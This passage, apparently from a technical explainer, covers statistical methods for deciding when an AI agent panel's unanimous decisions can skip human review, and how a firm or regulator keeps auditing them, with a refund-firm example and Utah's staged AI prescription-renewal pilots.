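| At least three agree | 1,000 | 74 | 7.4% | 8.9% |

The firm would accept decisions on four votes if it used the observed error rate, but would require a unanimous vote if it used the upper bound. The four-vote rule's true error rate in this example is 3.4%, which is within the tolerance, but the firm would need roughly 9,000 labelled decisions to have a good chance of showing that the rule meets it.

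Each bound has a 5% chance of being too low, so the more rules a firm tries, the more likely it is to be misled, especially if it also varies the models, the instructions and the types of claim. If it tested 20 unsafe rules on separate samples, and each had a 5% chance of passing by luck, there would be a 64% chance that at least one passed. Testing them all on the same sample lowers that figure because the results overlap, but it can still be far above 5%.

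The simplest remedy is the *Bonferroni correction*, which divides the permitted chance of error by the number of rules. With 20 rules, the firm would test each at 99.75% confidence instead of 95%. The upper bound for 10 errors in 500 would then rise from 3.4% to 4.5%, so the rule would no longer meet a 4% tolerance.

*Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021) builds a general method from such corrections. The method approves a candidate rule only if the labelled cases give strong evidence that its error rate is at most α, the tolerance. With probability at least 1 − δ, where δ is the permitted chance of a mistake, every approved rule has a true error rate of at most α. The firm may therefore pick whichever approved rule accepts the most claims, without a further correction. The guarantee requires the labelled and future cases to be independent draws from the same source,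 but it holds even if the agents are inaccurate or make the same mistakes.

A firm with only a few vote rules can avoid the correction by using *fixed-sequence testing*. It sets the order of the rules in advance, usually from strictest to loosest, and tests each at the full 95% confidence until one fails. It then approves only the rules that passed. The firm can approve an unsafe rule only if the first unsafe rule in the sequence passes, which has at most a 5% chance of happening. In the table, unanimity passes and the four-vote rule fails, so the firm approves only unanimity.

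The firm should also decide beforehand how many claims to label. If it recalculates the bound after every 50 labels and stops as soon as a rule passes, it again gives an unsafe rule many chances to pass.

### Conformal risk control

Another method controls the error rate on average. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, assign a loss to each case, such as 1 if the system accepts a wrong decision and 0 otherwise. They then choose the loosest rule for which

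(total loss on the n labelled cases + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α.

The extra 1 allows for the worst possible result on the next case. On the refund firm's 1,000 labelled claims, the four-vote rule accepts 29 wrong decisions, which gives 30 / 1,001, or 3.0%. The rule would pass if the firm tolerated wrong accepted decisions on 3.5% of all claims.

This method assumes that the cases are *exchangeable*, meaning that their order carries no information, which is a slightly weaker assumption than independence. Its guarantee is also weaker, because the expected loss stays within α only when averaged over all the samples the firm might have drawn. The rule chosen from the sample it did draw may exceed α. In a test on medical images with a 10% target, the loss averaged 9.87% over 1,000 random splits, with a standard deviation of 1.14 points, so many individual splits must have exceeded 10%.

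The method also requires that a stricter rule never increases the loss. This holds when the loss is the number of wrong accepted decisions as a share of all claims, but not when it is their share of accepted decisions, in which case the original guarantee can fail badly. For example, if a rule accepts 100 decisions, four of them wrong, and a stricter rule drops 50 of the right ones, the error rate among accepted decisions doubles from 4% to 8%.

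Angelopoulos (2026), in *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses*, restored a guarantee for this case by adding an allowance. The accepted-error rate is, on average, at most

α + 2 × max(α, 1 − α) × E[K] / (n + 1),

where K is the furthest the threshold could move, counted in cases, if the firm left out one labelled case. With 1,000 labelled cases, a 4% target and an average K of five, the allowance is about one percentage point. It is small when the confidence score ranks cases well. The proof assumes that no two cases have the same score, so it does not apply directly to vote counts. For a firm choosing among three vote rules, the binomial bound with fixed-sequence testing is simpler, and its promise covers the particular sample the firm has drawn.

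### Cho and Sun's test of an AI workflow

In *Principled Human–AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows*, Cho and Sun (2026) applied these ideas to a system in which one model answers a question and another, the verifier, checks the answer. The verifier gives each answer a score from 0 to 1 and some feedback. If the score is below a threshold, the first model revises its answer and the verifier scores it again. A release rule sets the threshold and the maximum number of rounds. The system releases the first answer that reaches the threshold, or passes the question to a person if none does within that many rounds.

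Before launch, the organisation runs the system on pilot questions and assigns each one a threshold at random. When an answer reaches its threshold, an expert judges whether it is right. The organisation stops collecting after a number of judgments it set in advance. For each threshold with m judged answers, of which k are wrong, Cho and Sun calculate the chance of seeing k errors or fewer if the true error rate were exactly at the tolerance. A low chance is evidence that the threshold is safe. They correct for testing several thresholds with a weighted version of Holm's method, which tests the most promising threshold first and relaxes the requirement slightly after each success. The organisation then uses the approved threshold that releases the most answers, or sends everything to people if none passes.

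In the main study, the tolerance was 5% and the confidence 90%. The method therefore has at most a 10% chance of selecting a rule whose true error rate is above 5%. The questions came from MultiHiertt, a public test on financial reports with complicated tables. GPT-5.4-mini answered them and GPT-6 Luna checked the answers, for up to ten rounds. Accuracy rose from 53.6% after one round to 88.7% after ten, so releasing every final answer would have broken the 5% limit. Cho and Sun set aside 1,000 questions for testing, drew pilot questions from the other 7,495, and repeated the calibration 30 times for each number of judgments. They also tried rules that relied on the verifier's scores alone:

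| Method | Answers released without review | Share of those wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Calibrated on 1,000 expert judgments | 2.5% | 1.2% |
| Calibrated on 2,000 | 11.5% | 1.2% |
| Calibrated on 3,000 | 17.5% | 1.2% |
| Calibrated on 5,000 | 24.2% | 1.2% |
| Three scores in a row of at least 0.90 | 86.9% | 8.2% |
| Five scores in a row of at least 0.95 | 76.9% | 5.7% |
| Three perfect scores in a row | 1.3% | 0% |

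The rise from 2.5% to 24.2% occurred because the method approved a rule more often. With 1,000 judgments, it approved a rule in 3 of the 30 repetitions and sent everything to people in the other 27. With 5,000, it chose the same rule in 29 of the 30 repetitions. That rule releases an answer as soon as it gets a perfect score in any of the ten rounds, and it released 25% of the test answers. An organisation that runs one calibration with 1,000 judgments should therefore expect to automate either none of its questions, which is much more likely, or a quarter of them.

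Approving a rule with a 1.2% error rate took thousands of judgments because few of them concerned that rule. The pilot divided its questions among three thresholds, and only about a quarter of questions ever got a perfect score. Of 1,000 judgments, about 120 would have been on answers with perfect scores, and a single error among those could block approval.

The "expert judgments" were the test's published answers, which a program compared with the system's answers. Real experts would cost more and agree less often. Cho and Sun checked the grading against the original reports with the help of an AI coding agent, and dropped 377 questions that had no reliable answer.

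### Why a small margin needs so many labels

The closer the true error rate is to the tolerance, the more labeled cases a test needs to tell them apart. Halving the gap takes about four times as many cases, because random variation in the observed rate shrinks only with the square root of the sample size.

Cho and Sun confirmed this in a simulation with a 10% tolerance and a target of automating 90% of tasks. With a gap of five percentage points, 600 expert judgments gave a 90% chance of reaching the target. With a gap of one point, the same chance required 16,300 judgments, 27 times as many. They also proved that no method can avoid this inverse-square growth, even one that chooses which answers to send to experts as it goes along. Running the AI more often does not help either, because it is impossible to tell from its scores alone how often the experts would reject its answers.

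For the refund firm, whose unanimous decisions are wrong 2% of the time, the number of labelled unanimous claims that gives a 90% chance of passing at 95% confidence is roughly:

| Tolerance | Gap | Labels needed |
|---|---|---|
| 4% | 2 points | 700 |
| 3% | 1 point | 2,200 |
| 2.5% | 0.5 points | 7,700 |

At a 2.5% tolerance, the firm would have to label more unanimous claims than it receives in a month. If better agents cut the true error rate to 1%, it would have to label only about 700 to meet the same tolerance.

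On 1,676 especially hard financial questions, Cho and Sun's best rule was wrong on only 1.5% of the answers it released from the calibration pool. But with a 5% tolerance and up to 800 judgments, the method approved no rule in any repetition. With a 10% tolerance and 800 judgments, it approved that rule in 22 of 30 repetitions. If no rule passes, a firm may therefore have a good panel but too few judgments to show it.

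### From one verifier's score to vote counts

Cho and Sun's score came from a single verifier, but their test does not depend on where the score comes from. A firm with a voting panel can use the number of matching votes as the score and give each agent one round. With five agents and yes/no answers, it has to test only three rules, compared with 30 in the financial study.

A label can also count towards the test of more than one vote rule, because sealed votes stay the same whichever rule the firm applies. A labelled unanimous claim counts towards the test of all three rules, and a four-to-one claim towards two of them. In Cho and Sun's system, by contrast, a stricter threshold can lead the first model to revise its answer again, so a judgment made at one threshold cannot generally count towards another.

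A stricter threshold does not always lower the error rate. On the hard financial questions, with a threshold of 0.90, 13.5% of the answers that passed in the first round were wrong, compared with 24.7% of those that passed only in a later round. Revising a weak answer can produce one that passes the verifier but is still wrong. Cho and Sun also constructed an example in which three increasingly strict thresholds release the same number of answers, with error rates of 33%, 67% and 0%.

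Vote counts can behave this way too when agents share errors. In the earlier example of five agents that all miss the same 1% of bad claims, suppose that 5% of claims are bad. Of the claims that all five agents approve, 0.09% are bad, compared with 0.06% of those that at least four approve. If the tolerance were between these two rates, fixed-sequence testing from strictest to loosest would stop at unanimity and never test the rule requiring at least four approvals, which is safe. A firm that suspects such a pattern should test all its rules with a Bonferroni or Holm correction.

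### Whether a learned score can beat a vote count

Five agents answering yes or no can produce only three agreement levels. If unanimous decisions are wrong too often, the firm cannot set a stricter threshold. A score with many possible values would let the firm accept only the safest of the unanimous decisions.

Alves and Vermeersch compared several such scores by the share of answers each could automate with at least 95% accuracy. The share was 62.1% for their internal-state classifier, between 9.0% and 22.7% for three classifiers that read only the question and answer text, and 15.4% for the average probability of the words in the answer. It was only 0.5% when the model graded its own answer in a separate step. Those grades took only 13 distinct values over 10,705 answers, which left few places to set a threshold.

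A score can also match the average accuracy well and still be useless for setting a threshold. The model's stated confidence differed from its actual accuracy by only 7 percentage points on average, because it stayed close to the overall accuracy whether the answer was right or wrong. The internal-state classifier's gap was three times as large, but the classifier was far better at ranking right answers above wrong ones. The organisation can rescale a score that is consistently too low, but rescaling can't improve the ranking.

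Alves and Vermeersch give no statistical guarantee for their thresholds. When they tested thresholds on answers they had not used to set them, one text classifier with a 97% target reached only 94.2%, so its error rate was nearly twice the intended 3%. They also left out methods that compare repeated answers, because those cost more to run. So their study does not show whether a learned score would beat a vote.

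Other evidence on that question is mixed, and most of it concerns one model answering several times:

- In *SCOPE* (2026), agreement among five answers from one model ranked right judgments above wrong ones no better than chance in five of six tests. A continuous score based on the model's probabilities did clearly better, although taking a majority vote made the judgments themselves more accurate.
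- *Diagnosing Verbalized Confidence in a Medical Vision-Language Model for Selective Prediction* (2026) found the reverse for images of bowel tissue, where agreement among five answers was a better guide than any form of stated confidence.
- *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026) accepted an agent's result only when three runs agreed. For three of four models, this gave 87% to 88% accuracy on 54% to 62% of tasks, an improvement of 6 to 14 points over a single run. Taking the majority answer on every task gained at most two points.

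A learned score can use votes as one input. *From BERT to Frontier Agents* (2026) combined vote share with signals that take little compute, such as answer length and agreement with a checking model. Of the 50 answers with the highest scores, 47 were right, compared with 62 of all 100. But the binomial upper bound on the error rate for three errors in 50 is about 15%, so this small test cannot support a 5% tolerance. The score in *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026) also depends on whether a panel's verdict changes when the input changes slightly, and it detected some errors on which the panel had largely agreed.

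The refund firm could start with a simpler rule, such as accepting unanimous decisions except on gifts bought abroad. That lowers the automation rate from 70% to 65% and the accepted-error rate from 2% to 1.2%. Because 1.2% is further below the 2.5% tolerance, the firm needs only about 1,100 labels to pass the test instead of 7,700.

The firm must use different claims for the final test from those it uses to find such groups or train a learned score. Alves and Vermeersch trained on about 75,000 graded answers, which they could get cheaply because the questions came with reference answers. *A Finite-Calibration Regime Map for LLM Judge Panels* (2026) recommends that an organisation that has to pay experts for every label choose from only a few designs, because larger panels and more complex ways of combining votes use up scarce labels.

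### What breaks the guarantee

All these guarantees depend on future cases resembling the labelled ones. If claims for gifts bought abroad rise from 500 to 2,000 of the 7,000 unanimous claims after Christmas, the error rate among unanimous decisions rises from 2.0% to 4.3%, even though the agents are no worse at either kind of claim. A rule that met a 4% error tolerance in October would exceed it in January. When Alves and Vermeersch applied their classifier with the same threshold to six new sets of questions, the share of accepted answers that were wrong rose from 5% to 12%.

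Some changes do less damage. Jung and colleagues set thresholds on answers from one group of chatbots, tested them on answers from another, and still met their targets in more than 90% of runs. But the task and the judging models stayed the same, and the firm cannot tell in advance whether a change will do this little damage, so it has to keep measuring errors after launch.

A change to the agents also ends the guarantee. Cho and Sun require both models, and the procedure for running them, to stay fixed from calibration onwards. If a supplier updates one of the refund firm's five models, or someone rewrites the instructions, the old labels show how the previous panel performed. The firm can still run the new panel on the same claims and count its errors against the experts' answers. But if it tries many versions on those claims and keeps the best, it needs fresh claims for the final test.

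Even when nothing changes, the guarantee covers only the average across accepted decisions. *From Debate to Decision* (2026), which applies a related method to AI agents that debate, warns that the method does not ensure safety for individual cases or subgroups. The refund firm could pass its test with an overall error rate of 4% while 12% of its decisions on foreign gifts were wrong. To protect customers with foreign gift claims, the firm would have to label enough of those claims to test them separately.

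The guarantee also depends on the accuracy of the experts' answers. If experts wrongly mark 1% of correct decisions as errors, a panel with a true error rate of 2% will appear to have an error rate of about 3%. If experts share the agents' misunderstandings, they will miss some errors, and the measured rate will be too low.

Sometimes no single right answer exists. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) re-examined three collections of human ratings used to test AI judges of software work. For every quality rated, the raters lacked high agreement on more than a third of the items. When six people rated how well a programmer's note described a change to the code, all six gave the same score to only 8.5% of the notes. Five-point scales leave more room for disagreement than a decision to approve or refuse. Still, combining such ratings into one "correct" score creates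 what He and colleagues call a "ground-truth illusion". The guarantee in *Trust or Escalate* has the same limitation because it concerns agreement with human preferences, which may be divided.

To find out how much disagreement between experts matters, the refund firm can have two experts judge each claim separately. It then runs the test twice, first counting every decision on a disputed claim as an error, then counting them all as correct. If the same rule passes both times, the disputes do not affect the choice. If it passes only when those decisions count as correct, the firm should settle what its policy means, or send that kind of claim to a person, before relying on the rule.

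## Checking accepted decisions at random, and changing the review rate over time

A test before launch covers only the claims and agents the firm had at the time. Once decisions take effect without review, the firm has to keep checking some of them and needs rules for when to check more.

### Errors that never reach a reviewer

Suppose the refund firm extends its return period from 30 days to 60 and nobody updates the agents' instructions. All five agents keep refusing claims made after day 30. If 300 of the 7,000 unanimous decisions each month are wrong for this reason, 300 customers lose money the firm owes them. No reviewer sees these claims, because the agents agree on them. The 3,000 split claims look the same as before, with about 600 wrong decisions among them.

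A random audit of 300 accepted decisions a month would include about 13 of the wrong refusals, three of them in the first week. Complaints would also reveal some of the wrong refusals eventually. Reviewing the split claims more carefully would not help, because the agents disagreed on those claims, and their error rate gives no information about claims on which the agents agreed. The firm needs the audit even if it expects almost no errors, because it bases that expectation on claims decided under the old policy.

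### How many decisions to check

If a share p of accepted decisions is wrong, a decision picked at random is right with probability 1 − p, and n such decisions are all right with probability (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>. A sample with no errors is good evidence that the true rate is below p if such a sample would be rare at that rate. At 95% confidence, "rare" means at most one time in 20:

(1 − p)<sup>n</sup> ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p), which is roughly 3 / p.

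| Error rate to rule out | Decisions to check, with no errors found |
|---|---|
| 2% | 149 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

This is the binomial bound from the pre-launch test, with the number of errors set to zero.

A panel's true error rate has to be well below the limit for the panel to pass such a test reliably. If the true rate is 1%, a sample of 149 decisions contains no errors only 22% of the time. The firm can plan a larger sample that allows for one error, because finding at most one error in 236 decisions also shows a rate below 2%. As in the pre-launch test, the firm has to choose the sample size in advance.

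The formula does not include the total number of accepted decisions, which makes little difference unless the sample is a large part of that total. If 140 of 7,000 decisions are wrong, 149 random checks will miss all the errors 4.8% of the time. With millions of decisions and the same error rate, they will miss them all 4.9% of the time. For a batch of 200 decisions, 105 checks are enough to rule out a 2% error rate with about the same confidence.

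Checking a fixed percentage of decisions therefore gives very uneven protection. Two percent of 500 decisions is ten checks, which would find no errors about four times in five even if 2% of the decisions were wrong. Two percent of 500,000 is 10,000 checks, far more than most firms need.

In the running example, auditing 300 of the 7,000 accepted decisions costs $1,500 a month and should find about six errors. Correcting them leaves 134, so the error rate falls only from 2.0% to 1.9%. The six corrections save $1,200 if the firm can still reverse the decisions, so the audit's net cost is about $300. One month's audit gives an imprecise estimate, because six errors in 300 decisions are compatible with a true rate of up to 3.9%. After a year of similar months, 72 errors in 3,600 decisions would lower that limit to 2.4%. The firm can pool months only while the agents and the claims stay much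 the same.

These numbers are correct only if the person checking finds every error. If auditors catch only 80%, the firm needs 186 clean checks instead of 149 to rule out a 2% error rate. The firm can give auditors more time and better information than ordinary reviewers get, since auditors check 300 claims instead of 3,000.

### Factories, auditors and lawyers

Factories have long used *acceptance sampling*, in which a buyer inspects a random sample from each batch and rejects the batch if the sample contains too many defects. The international standard, ISO 2859-1, starts from an *acceptance quality limit*, the worst average defect rate the buyer considers satisfactory. For a batch of 7,000 items and a limit of 2.5%, the buyer usually inspects 200 items and accepts the batch if at most ten are defective.

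The refund firm should not copy that plan. A batch with 5% of its decisions wrong, twice the limit, would still pass more than half the time. The plan mainly protects a supplier from having good batches rejected, and the standard's *switching rules* are meant to protect the buyer over a series of batches.

Inspection begins at the normal level. If two of any five or fewer consecutive batches fail, the buyer moves to tightened inspection, which in this example allows eight defects in 200 instead of ten. The buyer returns to normal inspection after five passes in a row. If five batches fail under tightened inspection, the buyer stops accepting batches based on samples until the supplier has fixed the process. Reduced inspection, with a sample of only 80, requires steady production and at least ten successive batches good enough to pass a stricter limit, and it ends after a single failure. The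 firm can likewise add checks quickly after bad results and remove them only after a long run of good ones.

Financial auditors have a way to measure errors in money. Before sampling, they set a *tolerable misstatement*, the largest total error they could accept in an account. In *monetary-unit sampling*, they then select individual dollars instead of transactions. Suppose the firm's 7,000 accepted claims add up to $560,000 and it will tolerate mistakes on 2% of that value. It could count through the claimed dollars in order and check the claim containing every 3,700th dollar, for about 150 checks. A $500 claim is then 25 times as likely to be picked as a $20 claim. The firm must use the amount claimed, not the amount paid, because a wrongly refused claim has a payment of zero and would never be picked.

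ISA 530, the international auditing standard on sampling, also requires auditors to project the errors in a sample onto the whole account. They may treat an error as a one-off only in extremely rare circumstances, and only when they are highly certain that it is one. The same rule would be useful for a refund team, which could otherwise dismiss each audit error as a one-off and soon report an error rate near zero.

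Lawyers face a problem very close to the firm's. In American lawsuits, each side has to hand over relevant documents, and software often ranks millions of files so that people read only the most promising. To check the rest, lawyers draw a random sample and count the relevant documents in it, which they call an *elusion test*. A low percentage can come from a good search or a poor one. Suppose 1% of the sample is relevant and the unread pile holds 100,000 documents, so the search missed about 1,000. If people had found 9,000 relevant documents, the search caught about 90% of all the relevant ones, but if they had found only 1,000, it caught about half.

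The refund firm can likewise compare the 140 errors among unanimous claims with the 600 among split claims. The acceptance rule sends 81% of the panel's errors to a person. If that share falls, disagreement has become a worse guide to where the errors are, even if the accepted-error rate is still 2%.

### Checking risky claims more often

A purely random audit spends most of its checks on ordinary claims, so it is tempting to check only the suspicious ones. Möller (2026), in *LLM-Assisted Review Prioritization for German Statutory Health Insurance Websites*, shows what that costs. An AI system sorted 56,198 pages from German health insurers' websites and set aside 37,983 as low priority. A model then took a closer look at 300 of those and flagged a possible problem on 100. But Möller had deliberately filled the sample with riskier pages, so the result does not mean that a third of the set-aside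 pages have problems. It gives no overall rate at all. (The second look also came from a single model, and no person confirmed the problems.)

The firm can favour risky claims and still estimate the overall rate if it knows each claim's chance of selection. It divides the accepted decisions into groups, samples at random within each, and scales each group's result up to its full size. In the earlier example, 500 of the 7,000 unanimous claims concern gifts bought abroad. Suppose the firm audits 100 of those and 200 of the rest:

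| Group | Accepted decisions | Audited | Errors found | Estimated errors in the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gifts bought abroad | 500 | 100 | 12 | 60 |
| All other claims | 6,500 | 200 | 2 | 65 |
| Total | 7,000 | 300 | 14 | 125 |

The raw result, 14 errors in 300, would give an error rate of 4.7%. The scaled estimate is 125 / 7,000, or 1.8%, close to the true 2.0%.

This design gives an overall estimate about as precise as one from 300 purely random checks, because each group is fairly uniform. It also more than halves the uncertainty about foreign gifts, since such a random sample would include only about 21 of them. The firm could divide claims by value or product in the same way.

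Concentrating audits too heavily on one type of claim makes the overall estimate unreliable. If the firm audited 280 gift claims and only 20 others, each error among the 20 would stand for 325 claims, and one unlucky draw could triple the estimate. Every accepted decision also needs some chance of selection. If the firm never audits small approvals, for example, it can't calculate their error rate from the audit results.

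### A staged release in Utah

A new system has no audit history, so an organisation can begin with full review and reduce it in stages. Utah is doing this with an AI system from the company Doctronic, which residents have been able to use since January 2026 to renew prescriptions for common drugs. The system cannot start a new treatment, change an existing one or renew a controlled substance, and it passes difficult cases to a doctor. Prescribing normally requires a licence, but the state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can suspend such rules for a trial. Doctronic describes the system as "multi-agent" but doesn't mention a vote, so the trial is an example of staged review, not of an acceptance rule.

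The terms are in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026). Although the title calls it a draft, both sides had signed it in October 2025. Utah has since approved similar trials, including one with Legion, whose system renews prescriptions for psychiatric drugs. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes another with Nolla Health, whose system issues first prescriptions for acne creams.

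| Trial | Doctors review every case before the prescription goes out | Doctors review every case afterwards | Later checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctronic | First 250 patients | Next 1,000 patients | 5–10% of renewals each month |
| Legion | First 250 requests | Next 1,000 requests | A random sample each month |
| Nolla | First 100 patients | Next 500 patients | A sample each week |

Under the signed terms, Doctronic's first stage covers the first 250 patients in total, and Mello's *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) gives the same figure. Some reports, including Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026), instead give it as the first 250 requests in each group of medicines. The agreement lists drugs in at least nine classes, so a limit for each class would mean at least 2,250 reviews. With 250 patients and 192 drugs, the average is 1.3 patients per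 drug, far too few to reveal a problem with any one drug.

Doctronic received 2,317 requests from January to September, or about 257 a month. At that rate, checking 5% to 10% of cases in the later stages would mean 13 to 26 checks a month. Collecting the 149 clean checks that rule out a 2% error rate would take between six months and a year. In the second stage, the agreement requires doctors to review every case, but Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the company will sample 10%. A clean review of 1,000 patients would rule out an error rate above 0.3%, but a clean review of a 10% sample, or 100 patients, would rule out only rates above 3%.

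Doctronic's agreement requires the company to measure how often doctors agree with the AI, but doesn't set a rate it must reach before moving to the next stage. Legion must reach more than 98% agreement on the first 250 decisions and more than 99% on the next 1,000, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy. Legion could meet these thresholds even if the true disagreement rates were above 2% and 1%, respectively. It could pass the first with four disagreements, which is compatible with a true disagreement rate of up to 3.6%, and the second with nine, which is compatible with a rate of up to 1.6%.

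Doctronic's early results would not have met Legion's first mark. During the first five months, its system recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the first doctor to review those recommendations agreed with 91% of them. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* explains that in the other 9%, the doctor wanted more information, such as laboratory results. A second doctor then reviewed these cases, which raised the share of recommended renewals approved by at least one doctor to 97%. The company quotes this higher figure, but second doctors apparently did not recheck the renewals that the first had approved, so their opinions could only raise the agreement rate. The reviewers were also Doctronic's own doctors.

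The system referred the remaining 28% of cases to a doctor instead of renewing the drug. Doctors considered 31% of these referrals overly cautious, which the state called appropriate for a new system.

The AI's rate of agreement with doctors should also be compared with the rate at which doctors agree with one another. State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the medical licensing board, reports that the two rates were the same. That is reassuring about ordinary judgment calls, but less so if the doctors and the AI are missing the same information. Researchers writing in *JAMA Internal Medicine*, whom Nonalgorithmic quotes, found no public evidence that the system can see patients' laboratory results or their doctors' notes. Some drugs on the list, such as levothyroxine for the thyroid, are safe only with regular blood tests. A doctor who judges a renewal from the facts the AI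 collected may approve it for the same reason the AI did. Similarly, the refund firm's auditors should get the delivery record from the carrier instead of relying on the file the agents read.

About three months into the trial, the state had received no reports of serious safety incidents, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Doctronic itself rated the risk as minor to moderate at most in the cases where its system and the doctors disagreed. By November, Nonalgorithmic reported 13 renewals with safety concerns in which both reviewing doctors had disagreed with the AI. It did not give the total number of renewals reviewed, so the rate can't be calculated. Ten volunteer clinicians are now checking the company's data for the state. The state has also removed one drug from the list.

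Doctors' groups objected early. In April, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to suspend the trial, arguing that every refill requires a fresh clinical decision. Its chair said members had learned of the programme from the news, according to ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026). The state refused, pointing out that doctors were still reviewing every renewal, as they still were in July. That answers only the objection to the first stage. The consumer group Public Citizen (2026) objected to the later stages, in which human review becomes "episodic rather than continuous".

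Reviewing a decision afterwards protects people only if someone can still undo it. A patient may have taken the wrong drug for a week before a doctor reads the file. For the refund firm, later review therefore suits refusals better than large payments, which should stay in the first stage longer.

### When to return to heavier review

Under Doctronic's agreement, the state can demand a plan to fix problems or end the trial at any time, but no event automatically returns the system to an earlier stage. A firm that specifies in advance which events will trigger such a return doesn't have to argue about them while errors accumulate.

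A model update should be one of them, along with any change to the agents' instructions or to the documents they receive. The firm can first test the new panel on claims with known answers, as it did before launch, and then audit more heavily until it has enough live results. Small adjustments count too. After doctors found many of Doctronic's referrals overcautious, its co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more medications. That would loosen the acceptance rule, and reviews done under the stricter rule would not show whether the looser one was safe. Mello uses the term *scope creep* for the general danger that a supplier will change a system after approval with less scrutiny than it faced at the start.

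Audit errors should trigger heavier review only when there are more than chance would explain. If the refund firm checks 75 accepted decisions a week, it should expect one or two errors, and reacting to each would keep it on permanent alert. Suppose it reacts to five or more in a week:

| True accepted-error rate | Chance of an alarm each week | Average wait for an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.7% | 57 weeks |
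| 4% | 18% | 5.5 weeks |
| 6% | 47% | 2 weeks |
| 10% | 88% | 1 week |

The rule gives about one false alarm a year and detects a sudden, severe failure at once, but it is slow to detect a doubling of the error rate. A running total over eight weeks makes a doubling easier to detect, because 600 checks should find 12 errors at a 2% rate and 24 at a 4% rate. The firm should also look at the causes of errors. If two errors in a week come from the same misread policy, there may be hundreds more, and the firm should search for similar claims straight away.

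A new kind of case needs its own rule, because people auditing at random can take months to notice it. If a new product brings in 50 accepted claims a month, an audit of 300 out of 7,000 would include about two of them. The firm should send all such claims to people at first and start accepting them only after measuring their error rate separately.

Agreement levels are the cheapest warning because the firm can count votes on every claim without paying anyone to check the answers. With 2,500 claims a week, the share of unanimous claims would move by more than three points by chance in only about one week in a thousand. A larger change means that the claims or the agents have changed. If one agent starts dissenting far more often than the others, it may have lost access to a file. If all five disagree more, the claims have probably become harder, and the firm should expect a longer queue for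 its reviewers.

If an alarm makes the firm suspect a problem but doesn't confirm one, the firm should check more decisions, perhaps 600 a month instead of 300. But a larger audit still removes very few errors, so once the evidence shows that the error rate is above the tolerance, the firm has to stop accepting the affected decisions. Sending all 7,000 unanimous claims to people would overwhelm the reviewers and probably lower their catch rate, so it is better to hold back one type of claim or let some customers wait. After fixing the cause, the firm can require several good weeks in a row before returning to normal, as the factories do.

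Reducing the audit after a long run of good results is reasonable, but ending it would leave the firm with no way to notice a new error that all five agents share.

### When agreement rises

Agreement can rise because the agents have improved, because the claims have become easier, or because the agents have become more alike. In each case the rise looks like success, because it increases the automation rate and shortens the review queue. Agents can become more alike if two suppliers build their latest products on the same underlying model, or if someone gives all five agents the same worked examples. Letting agents discuss a case before they vote has a similar effect, as Shu's experiment showed.

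Suppose an update raises the share of unanimous refund claims from 70% to 80%. The 1,000 newly unanimous claims used to be split, and the panel's majority was wrong on 200 of them. If the agents now all give the answers that the majority gave before, the panel is exactly as accurate as it was, but the errors have moved:

| | Before the update | After the update |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted decisions | 7,000 | 8,000 |
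| Wrong accepted decisions | 140 (2.0%) | 340 (4.3%) |
| Referral reviews | 3,000 | 2,000 |
| Errors that take effect, including those reviewers miss | 260 | 420 |
| Monthly cost of reviews and errors | $67,000 | $94,000 |

The firm saves $5,000 on reviews and loses $32,000 to errors that its reviewers used to catch. A manager who tracks only the automation rate and the review budget would see both improve and miss the loss.

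The ordinary audit would detect this slowly, finding about 13 errors a month instead of six. The firm can find out much faster by running the old and new panels on the same claims and checking 100 of those that changed from split to unanimous. About 20 of the 100 will be wrong if the agents have merely become more alike, but only about two if the agents are now as accurate on these claims as on the other unanimous ones. To make this comparison, the firm has to save each agent's votes on past claims before the update, because a supplier may withdraw the old model.
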